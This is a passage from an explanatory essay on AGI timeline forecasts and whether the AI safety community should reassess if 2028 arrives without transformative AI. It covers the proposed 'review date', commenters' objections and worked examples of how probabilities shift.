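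Laughead's remark is still worth taking seriously, because a person who has given up a degree or a career for a belief has a similar reason not to doubt it. But he said it to comfort a man who had asked him for help, and one speech can't show how a whole group thinks. Martin had also named a day, so her prophecy failed completely when that day passed, whereas someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 has already allowed for it not arriving by then. If it doesn't, that forecaster can rationally keep most of her beliefs. Some of Martin's followers still believed in flying saucers after leaving her, and an AGI forecaster could likewise give up a date but keep the worldview behind it.

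### Setting a review date in advance

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that if January 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025, people in the AI safety community should pause and question their focus on doom. Its author, whom commenters call Val, compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Val was also the critic who asked Kokotajlo whether he had really believed in his date.

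Val suspected that distress was driving much of the talk of doom. Val's post compares this talk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever while repeating itself. Val's parents thought each generation had its own looming catastrophe, such as overpopulation or the millennium bug. Val accepted that the danger from AI may also be real, which makes the idea hard to test. When a commenter asked for evidence, Val suggested that a community biased by distress would keep finding that AGI was further away than it had thought, but admitted that this would be a slow and noisy test. In 2026 the dates on FutureSearch's chart moved earlier, so they have not always moved later.

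Most objections concerned the year. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period, and that a review in 2028 would make no sense under about 80% of published forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 7% chance of arriving in each year from 2028 on. Her median is the start of 2033. If 2028 begins without AGI, she should spread the remaining 85% over the later years, which moves her median to early 2034. A delay of one year is hardly a reason to abandon her work. Someone who had given AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 would have much more to explain.

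Another commenter replied that the public mostly hears the early dates, because *AI 2027* and similar works get the most attention. If 2028 is quiet, the commenter argued, people who formed their views from those works should reconsider, even if the specialists don't need to. The first commenter agreed that the attention was lopsided and expected many people to conclude that the specialists had confidently predicted a very early date.

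Commenters also suggested better dates and signs to watch. One proposed 2032 or 2034, because if AI hasn't transformed the world by about 2030, growth in computing power will probably slow substantially, and progress in algorithms depends on that growth. Another recommended watching whether companies begin building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 and 2028, and whether the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing. These signs are easier to check than whether the world "feels" the same, and the revenues have already risen steeply.

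One commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines, but not about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. Someone else thought people should do the reverse of what was proposed, relaxing more today and working harder as AGI gets closer.

Val also foresaw that if 2027 passes without disaster, believers could say the warning had prevented it. By late 2026 that excuse had become more plausible, because company heads were calling for a slowdown. A fair review would require settling in advance how much of a slowdown would excuse a missed forecast. For example, the community could agree that a delay of a few months doesn't excuse a forecast that is wrong by several years.

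The 2022 tournament already has a review date of this kind, in a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.
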